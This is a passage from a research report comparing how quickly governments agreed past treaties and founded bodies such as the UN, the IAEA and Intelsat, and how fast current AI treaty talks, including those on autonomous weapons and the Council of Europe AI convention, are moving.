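Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963 because they left out underground tests, which had blocked agreement for five years. The conference that opened in 1958 had sought to ban all nuclear tests. Small underground explosions were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

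Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space are much easier to detect from a distance than underground tests, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of such a ban in August 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both sides had stronger reasons to reduce tensions. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, and on 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a partial ban. Delegates met on 15 July and initialled the text on 25 July.

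Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to ratify the Partial Test Ban Treaty for it to take effect. All three could keep testing underground, and they did. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963. France and China refused to join and continued atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three original members considered the treaty worthwhile without them.

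### Rules for space before anyone reached the Moon

By the time President Johnson proposed a space treaty in May 1966, governments had agreed on much of its content. In 1963 the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a declaration that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of space. It had also called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty on the same day in June 1966, and a UN legal committee began work on them in July. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the Americans accepted the wider scope. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that hosted tracking stations for one space power to offer the same terms to others, but eventually settled for a much weaker clause.

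The UN General Assembly endorsed the text of the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, after five governments, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, had ratified it.

Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty without a disaster forcing them to act. The two superpowers were racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of winning, so a ban on claiming territory there protected whichever arrived second. They also gave up little by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, because their ground-based missiles could already reach any target and the treaty allows those missiles to pass through space. It lets members visit each other's bases on the Moon, but it has no system for inspecting satellites.

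### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two conventions, one requiring countries to report any nuclear accident that might affect their neighbours and the other helping countries get emergency assistance.

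Experts worked on both texts from 21 July to 15 August, and governments adopted them on 26 September. Each needed only three states to take effect. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

The experts could start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The new duties were also light. Governments did not have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

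Governments took much longer to agree on rules for running reactors safely than on warning each other about accidents. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Even that convention relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. The accident made governments willing to promise warnings, but not to accept outside control of their power stations.

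### A landmine treaty without the great powers

In May 1996, existing talks on landmines, which worked by consensus, produced tighter restrictions instead of a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, although no treaty existed yet.

Austria wrote a draft, and governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. Some countries, including the United States, wanted to negotiate instead in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Canada and its partners went ahead separately. The final negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

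The United States came to Oslo but asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September. Delegates adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 governments signed it. It took effect on 1 March 1999, about six months after the fortieth state ratified it.

Russia and China also stayed out. Many members gave up little by joining, since they did not make mines or expect to need them. But a country's need for mines can change. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided they might need mines to defend their borders, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

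### Nine possible conditions for speed

The five cases suggest nine conditions that might make a treaty fast. The ratings in the next table involve judgement, especially for the Montreal Protocol. "Essential parties" are those the agreement would be largely pointless without, and "cheap compliance" means that complying cost little for the states that joined.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban | Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear accident conventions | Mine Ban Treaty |
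|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Few essential parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow scope | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A text already drafted | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap compliance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple verification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| A leading great power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A deadline | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
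| Objectors left out | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of the nine factors has a clear "yes" in all five cases. A drafted text and cheap compliance come closest, each with four "yes" ratings and one "partly". The Outer Space Treaty shows that governments can move quickly without a shock, and the Mine Ban Treaty shows that they can do it without a great power in charge. Leaving out objectors sped up the landmine talks, but the Montreal negotiators used trade restrictions to bring potential holdouts in.

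### Where the same conditions failed

Each condition also appears in at least one case that was slow or produced no treaty.

| Condition | Counter-example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A shock | Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Guidelines, but no convention until after Chernobyl |
| Few essential parties | SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons | 6.6 years of talks, and it never entered into force |
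| Narrow scope | Fissile material cut-off treaty | No text 31.6 years after the mandate |
| A text already drafted | International criminal court, drafted in 1951 | Governments adopted a statute 47 years later |
| Cheap compliance | Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 10.7 years from adoption to entry into force |
| Simple verification | Ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, proposed in 1959 | The Soviet Union refused it for four years |
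| A leading great power | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with strong US support | The US Senate rejected it, and it is still not in force |
| A deadline | Climate talks in Copenhagen, 2009 | Governments took six more years to adopt a treaty |
| Objectors left out | Law of the Sea Convention, adopted over US opposition | 12.5 years from adoption to entry into force |

The two nuclear accidents are useful to compare because the subject was the same. Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and did no serious harm abroad. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, so many governments had a direct interest in being warned of another accident. The earlier accident still helped indirectly, because the experts in 1986 could draw on the guidelines that followed it.

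The test ban shows that a convenient design achieves little when a government does not want a deal. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which would have avoided most of the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev rejected this and insisted on a complete ban. By 1963 both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests, and relations between Moscow and Beijing had broken down. Negotiators then agreed on a similar proposal in ten days.

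Of the nine factors, a low cost of compliance seems to matter most for getting a text agreed quickly, though the cost has to be weighed against what each government expects to gain. In 1987 replacing CFCs looked expensive, but the US government expected the benefits to be far greater. Governments agreed quickly on the law of treaties because it required little of them, then put off ratifying it because it wasn't urgent. Drafting and deadlines probably save time only if the governments that matter already want an agreement.

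### Was Montreal good design or good luck?

Benedick calls science the indispensable element in the protocol's success. He also credits scientists who worked closely with governments, companies that were more pragmatic than ideological, and leaders who acted before they had proof. He insists that the protocol was "by no means inevitable". As the chief American negotiator, he had some reason to emphasise diplomacy, but the documents on the dispute in Reagan's cabinet support him.

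Barrett, an economist, gives more weight to the treaty's incentives. He accepts that conditions were unusually favourable, because ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were affordable, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. But he thinks the treaty's design also made a huge difference. He compares it with the Kyoto Protocol, which had no effective penalty for staying out. Eleven years after Montreal, governments had largely secured the ozone layer's recovery, but at the same point after Kyoto they were only beginning to carry out its first limits.

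Barrett's explanation is more about whether a treaty works than how quickly governments negotiate it. The two are connected because a government is more willing to accept costly limits if it expects its competitors to accept them too. In later research, Barrett argued that the Paris Agreement does not provide this assurance, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Paris still entered into force in under a year, so a treaty can be quick partly because it enforces little.

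Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the Montreal approach would transfer easily to climate change, where a few powerful industries would bear the costs and the benefits would be widely spread. The political scientist DeSombre likewise calls the Montreal experience "remarkably particular". GESDA, a Geneva foundation that works on science and diplomacy, writes in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* that most experts now see the Montreal Protocol as a fortunate case in which science, industry and politics aligned.

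### What five fast treaties cannot prove

All five cases were chosen because they were fast, so they cannot show how often the same conditions lead to slow treaties. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 treaties are fast, and 8 of those 10 have a narrow scope. If 60 of the 90 slow treaties are also narrow, then only 8 of the 68 narrow treaties are fast (about 12 per cent), compared with 2 of the 32 broad ones (about 6 per cent). Narrow treaties would be more likely than broad ones to be fast, but most would still be slow.

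Five cases also cannot separate the effects of nine yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways. Some conditions tend to occur together. A narrow treaty is usually easier to draft and cheaper to comply with, so it is hard to tell which of these saved time. The counter-examples are also hand-picked, which weakens them as evidence.

Hindsight can also distort the ratings. GESDA describes the ozone science as solid and little contested, but Benedick remembers unproven theories and computer models that sometimes contradicted each other. Governments also did not know in 1987 that replacing CFCs would cost much less than they expected, so someone filling in the table that year might have given the Montreal Protocol a "no" for cheap compliance.

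## How long has it taken to found international bodies with real powers?

Most of the fast treaties prohibited governments from doing something. A chartering treaty would also have to create an authority and give it powers, so the treaties that founded international bodies are closer precedents. The United Nations, the European Coal and Steel Community, the IAEA and Intelsat each took about two to four years to go from official proposal to legal existence. Governments never agreed on a fifth body, the atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946 under the Baruch Plan. It would have had the strongest powers over a dangerous technology.

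### The UN Charter

Fifty countries signed the Charter that founded the United Nations on 26 June 1945, after a two-month conference in San Francisco. The conference could be that short because a few governments had already written most of the text.

Leo Pasvolsky, an official in the US State Department, began planning a new world organisation in 1939. The work stalled when war broke out and restarted in early 1942. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year the draft had all the main parts of the final UN Charter. On 30 October 1943 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China publicly committed to founding an organisation. They turned the American draft into a joint proposal at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944.

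According to *Research note on the UN Charter* (van der Merwe and Hadshar), the United States and Britain did most of the work on the Charter, mostly before the San Francisco conference. American accounts leave Britain out, but the note cites a later history's argument that British officials let the Americans take the credit to keep American voters' support. The note is based on only 20 hours of research and no expert has reviewed it, but the dates support its main point. At San Francisco the great powers could veto amendments from smaller countries. Campaign groups won a commission on human rights and a formal role for themselves, but the delegates ignored them on security and the veto.

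The Charter gave the Security Council the power to order sanctions or military action, and required every member of the United Nations to obey its decisions. But it also let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France each veto any decision that wasn't procedural, so the five countries best able to resist the council gave up very little to it.

The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Roosevelt tried hard to avoid a repeat. He brought senior Republicans into the planning, and in 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions supporting an international organisation. The State Department mailed the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, and it took effect on 24 October, after the five permanent members and most of the other signatories had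 ratified it.

Founding the United Nations took almost exactly two years from the commitment of October 1943, and about six from Pasvolsky's first work on it. The conference alone lasted two months, even though its delegates started with an agreed draft. That is twice as long as the convention Forethought has proposed for an AI emergency.

### Six countries pool their coal and steel

On 9 May 1950 France's foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a single authority that other European countries could join. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, had drafted the proposal in secret with a few colleagues. France required governments to accept the principle of a shared authority before joining the talks, and Britain refused. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg began negotiating on 20 June 1950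 and signed a treaty on 18 April 1951, ten months later.

Under the treaty, the six countries gave up real powers over coal and steel to a High Authority of nine people who could not take instructions from any government. It could tax coal and steel companies, fine them and block their mergers, and its decisions applied to them directly, without a national law. The Netherlands and other small countries worried about giving nine officials so much power, so the negotiators added a council of ministers, whose agreement the High Authority needed for its most drastic measures, such as production quotas in a crisis.

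West Germany had an unusual reason to agree. It was still under Allied occupation, and an international authority already controlled how much coal and steel the Ruhr could export. The treaty replaced this imposed control with one that Germany shared as an equal. France gained secure access to German coal and some assurance that German steel would not supply another war. The main delay came from a separate dispute over breaking up the Ruhr's big companies. American officials pressed the Germans to settle it in March 1951.

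Six parliaments then had to approve the treaty, which took longer than negotiating it. It entered into force on 23 July 1952, and the High Authority started work on 10 August with Monnet as its president. The common market opened for coal in February 1953 and for steel that May, about three years after Schuman's speech.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a treaty on governing AI, because it would have put a new and very dangerous technology under one international authority. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a twelve-member commission on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the commission, presented the plan on 14 June.

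He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Countries would stop making atomic weapons, and the United States would get rid of its own once the controls were working. The Soviet Union objected to three parts of the plan.

Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. Most members of the United Nations at the time were friendly to the United States, so the Soviet Union would have been letting a hostile majority authorise action against it. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan without this clause, thought the clause was provocative and also pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war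 whatever the voting rules were.

**Inspection.** The authority's staff would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium and run plants there. Soviet leaders saw this as spying and as foreign control of their industry. In June 1947 they offered periodic inspections of declared sites, but the United States considered these too weak to find a hidden bomb programme.

The United States wanted working controls on atomic weapons before it gave up its bombs, and it set no date for giving them up. On 19 June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme while its rival still had bombs, while the United States would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan without knowing whether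 anyone else was building them.

The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Members had no veto in the commission, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar say a Soviet veto defeated the plan that day. The Soviet Union used its veto in June 1948, when the plan came before the Security Council. By then the talks had been deadlocked for well over a year.

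The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 3.2 years after Baruch's speech. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test. If the Baruch Plan had become a treaty as fast as the IAEA's statute later did, it would have entered into force about five months after the test.

More time might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might never have accepted an agreement that stopped it. A country that is behind has a reason to keep negotiating until it catches up, and its rival has a reason to keep its lead until it trusts the inspections. The United States and China would have the same reasons in talks on a governing AI.

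### A smaller atomic agency

President Eisenhower made a far more modest proposal on 8 December 1953. Governments would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for power stations, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up its bombs or let anyone else own its mines.

The Soviet Union at first demanded a ban on using nuclear weapons as a condition of taking part, but dropped the demand in 1954. Eight countries, including the United States, Britain and the main uranium producers, worked on a draft of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute. The group grew to twelve, including the Soviet Union and India, in early 1956. A conference of 81 countries approved the statute unanimously on 23 October 1956, after about a month of meetings. The longest argument was over safeguards, the checks that make sure countries don't use nuclear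 material for weapons. India complained that countries needing help would have to accept inspectors while the nuclear powers would not.

The IAEA's statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, after eighteen countries had ratified it, including at least three of five named nuclear or uranium-producing states. The agency held its first general conference that October. It had the right to inspect the projects it helped, but it had no rules for doing so and hardly any inspectors. Its members approved the first safeguards rules in 1961, for small reactors only. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, and the rules covered large reactors from 1964.

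The International Atomic Energy Agency did not begin inspecting all the nuclear material a country declared until the 1970s, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even those inspections missed undeclared sites in Iraq. In 1997, forty years after the agency opened, governments agreed on stronger powers for it to look for undeclared work. The uranium bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech never became important, because countries mostly bought their fuel directly from the United States and other suppliers.

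### Why Intelsat started on temporary terms

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a worldwide satellite communications system. In August 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build it with other countries. The United States had not yet held talks with other governments, but an international organisation existed two years later. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, attribute this speed to the United States being in a hurry, few parties taking part in the talks, and the agreement being only interim.

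The United States hurried mainly because it was losing the space race, although it led in communications satellites. The government also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built its own system that would serve only rich countries.

American officials kept the group small by avoiding the United Nations, where they expected poorer countries to demand equal votes. They asked the Soviet Union several times whether it wanted to discuss a joint system, and decided not to wait when it showed no interest. The European governments then made the group even smaller by bargaining as a bloc, although Comsat had wanted to deal with them one at a time. In an internal State Department note of March 1964, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, Chayes warned that Comsat's approach was probably impossible and was already irritating the Europeans.

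The interim terms worked because each side could get what it wanted most. The United States wanted control of early decisions, especially the type of satellite, while the Europeans cared more about the later period, when they expected to be stronger. In the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), officials wrote that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the system's early years, while no other Western country could launch such satellites. They expected the Europeans to accept American management at first if they got assurances about the permanent organisation.

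After months of talks, seventeen countries settled the text of an agreement on a global commercial communications satellite system at a four-day conference in Washington in July 1964. Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law* lists eleven governments that signed on 20 August, the day the agreement opened for signature. It took effect immediately. Any two governments could bring it into force by signing without conditions, according to the text published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

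A government that needed approval at home could sign, apply the agreement provisionally and count as a full member in the meantime. If it had neither approved the agreement nor started applying it within nine months of 20 August, its signature lapsed and the other members took over its share. Brazil began applying the agreement provisionally on 17 May 1965, and Greece made its signature unconditional on 19 May, one day before the deadline. Few of the treaties in the earlier sections pressured slow governments in this way. The method suits a body whose members own shares they don't want to lose, as members of an AGI project would.

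### What the interim terms fixed in place

Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States 61 per cent. Later members could take at most 17 per cent between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent. (MacAskill and Hadshar put the starting share at 60.1 per cent, but that would have fallen to 49.9 and lost the majority they describe, so Doyle's figure of 61 is probably right.)

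Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. For certain decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could only delay them.

These interim terms lasted more than three years longer than planned. The 1964 agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent arrangements, but it kept the interim ones in force until the permanent ones took effect. Talks opened in February 1969 and took 27 months, although a White House observer told the COMSAT History Project that the head of the American delegation had hoped to finish in one conference. The permanent agreement then needed ratification and entered into force on 12 February 1973.

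The United States kept its majority throughout this delay, and Comsat kept managing the system. Some early choices also outlasted the interim agreement. Intelsat had built its network around geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth, instead of the lower-flying ones that AT&T preferred. The 1964 text also required any permanent agreement to protect members' existing investments.

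The United States eventually gave up its dominance. The permanent agreement capped its vote at 40 per cent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979 and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) required ratification by two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, so it could have blocked the new terms alone and stayed on the interim ones.

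It is hard to know whether a government would be as accommodating about AI as the United States was about satellites. US control of the early satellites did not stop Europe from developing its own, and by the 1970s the United States had made the choices it cared about most. But a country that controlled the first AGI might become more dominant each year. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a growing lead could make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. They also point out that the United States depends on allies for chip-making in a way it never did for satellites, which would strengthen the allies' position but could slow the talks.

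Intelsat could also leave out the Soviet Union with little risk. The competing Soviet system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Leaving a rival out of an AGI project would be much riskier.

### From legal existence to a working body

Times in the table start from the first official public proposal or commitment. This was the October 1943 declaration for the United Nations, and the speeches by Schuman, Baruch, Eisenhower and Kennedy for the others. "Working" can mean several things, so the last column gives an early and a later milestone.

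| Body | Powers transferred | Founders | Proposal to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | Entry into force to working body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Ordering sanctions or force, subject to five vetoes | 51 original members | 1.7 years | 0.3 years | First Security Council meeting after 3 months, first binding economic sanctions after 21 years |
| Coal and Steel Community | Taxing, fining and regulating companies | 6 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | High Authority after 18 days, common market for coal after 7 months |
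| Baruch Plan | Owning or managing all dangerous atomic activity | None (12 on the commission) | Never agreed | – | – |
| IAEA | Supplying nuclear material and inspecting where states agree | 18 ratifications needed (81 countries approved the text) | 2.9 years | 0.8 years | First conference after about 2 months, first inspection after about 5 years |
| Intelsat (interim) | Owning and running a satellite network | 11 on the first day | 3.2 years | 27 days | First satellite after 7 months, global coverage after about 5 years |

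All four bodies opened within months, but most took years to do the main thing their founders wanted. The Security Council first imposed binding economic sanctions in 1966, against Rhodesia's white minority government. Its members never supplied the standing forces the Charter provided for. The International Criminal Court began its first trial in January 2009, six and a half years after it came into being.

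Intelsat launched its first satellite quickly because Comsat had ordered it before the agreement existed. An AI institution that hired existing companies and data centres could start quickly too. Inspection would probably be slower. The IAEA needed about five years to write rules and begin checking reactors, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. A chartering treaty that banned AI training outside its own project would need inspectors from the first day.

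### Did greater powers mean a slower treaty?

Among the four bodies that governments did found, greater powers did not mean a slower treaty. The Coal and Steel Community took the most power from its own members and went from proposal to treaty text the fastest. The IAEA was the weakest and took more than three times as long. Who gave up the power also matters. The permanent members kept vetoes in the Security Council, the United States kept its majority in Intelsat, and the nuclear powers did not have to let the IAEA inspect their weapons programmes. West Germany gave up a great deal of control in 1951, but the occupying powers already held most of it.

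The Baruch Plan would have required a great power to hand control of its most important military project to a body whose decisions it could not veto. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community tried something similar with a joint European army, and also failed. France proposed the army in October 1950, and the six signed a treaty to create it in May 1952. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, when four of the other five countries had already ratified it.

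Five cases can't establish much about timing. Four treaties can finish in 24 orders, so even a perfect match between power and speed would occur by chance 1 time in 24. Ranking such different powers is also a matter of judgement. The cases aren't independent, since Eisenhower asked for so little in 1953 partly because Baruch had asked for so much. All five date from 1943 to 1964, when the United States was unusually dominant, and it led or at least pushed hard for each one.

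## How fast have governments moved on AI so far?

The United States, which backed all of those earlier bodies, opposes a global authority over AI. Governments have finished only one binding AI treaty, a human rights convention that is not yet in force. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents.

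### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Governments first met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They set up a group of experts in 2016 and agreed on eleven nonbinding principles in 2019.

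The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus. It has adopted no new limits on any weapon for 30 years, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's coverage. (A 2003 protocol deals with explosives left behind after a war.)

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. By that autumn, the most his supporters could hope for was a mandate to start negotiating one, granted at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 22 October, 50 states called for experts to negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That schedule was ambitious, since the talks on the International Criminal Court took about 125 days.

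The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports support his main points.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
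2. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law and add rules "where appropriate".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
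5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The majority kept making concessions because it needed Russia's agreement and Russia did not need a mandate. If the talks had collapsed, the states that wanted a treaty would have had nothing, and Russia would have stayed free to develop the weapons. When talks require consensus, the government that cares least about a deal can therefore get the most concessions.

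### Who objected?

Russia objected most openly. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), its procedural complaints forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept.

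Other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But Bot Mutiny includes France and Germany among the 50 states that had asked for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier. China was open to a new protocol, but it has previously defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban might cover few real ones.

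The experts now have until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Any of the 128 parties can block a binding version then, as Russia did this time. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, Anews reported. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed negotiations before the conference, complained that "diplomats are very slow," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

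If governments adopt a binding protocol in 2028, they will have done so about 14 years after their first meeting. The CCW's last two new protocols took 2.8 and 3.0 years to enter into force after adoption. At that pace, the rules would take effect in about 2031.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. They took about that long to negotiate the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

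A new treaty on autonomous weapons would have plenty of support. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that called for negotiations. That number is almost unchanged from November 2023, when 164 states voted for the first resolution on the subject, which asked mainly for a report from the Secretary-General. These governments now want more, but they have not won over the military powers that objected.

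### A finished treaty that has not taken effect

Governments moved much faster at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2019, a committee began studying whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee started drafting in April 2022, and foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, Agence Europe reported. The European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, also took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

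Negotiations took 2.1 years, close to the median of 2.3 years for the fifteen well-known treaties. Counting from 2019, the process took about five years, the same time the Mine Ban Treaty took from first proposal to adoption.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Ten of these signatories, including the United States and Britain, had signed on the first day. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, more than 20 months after signing.

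Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. That would be almost 2.9 years after adoption, compared with a median of 1.7 years for the earlier treaties that took effect.

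This delay is striking because five is a low threshold and the convention requires fairly little. It sets out principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability, and requires governments to assess risks and give people a way to complain. But Council of Europe guidance on the convention lists several large gaps:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- Governments do not have to apply it when they are protecting national security, although they must still respect international law.
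- It does not cover research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Governments can choose whether to apply its provisions directly to private companies or take other measures.

These gaps cover much of what a chartering treaty would have to control. A company training the world's most powerful model could count most of that work as research, and an army's AI systems would be exempt. The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention.

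Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, attributes the slow ratification partly to the usual need for domestic approval. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would start work once the convention took effect. It could not punish anyone, but over time it could shape how the convention's rather general rules are interpreted. Governments already get some credit for signing, so they may feel little pressure to ratify. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has a binding form but so far works mainly as a signal.

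### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved quickly since September 2026, but only on small steps. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, a White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps but called the first the "China-US AI Dialogue".

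Nobody has explained publicly what counts as an incident or what each side would have to report. One investor suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that a stolen model, an AI-assisted hack and a market crash could all qualify. The Tribune's opinion piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* contrasts this with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

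On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

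This agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone strike on a single vehicle would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

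The Shenzhen meeting took place in the same week as the weapons conference in Geneva. American delegates in Geneva said the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the delegates still would not commit to a binding treaty. The US government seems more comfortable with a spoken understanding between two leaders than with rules that other countries could hold it to.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce, so AI may not get much attention.

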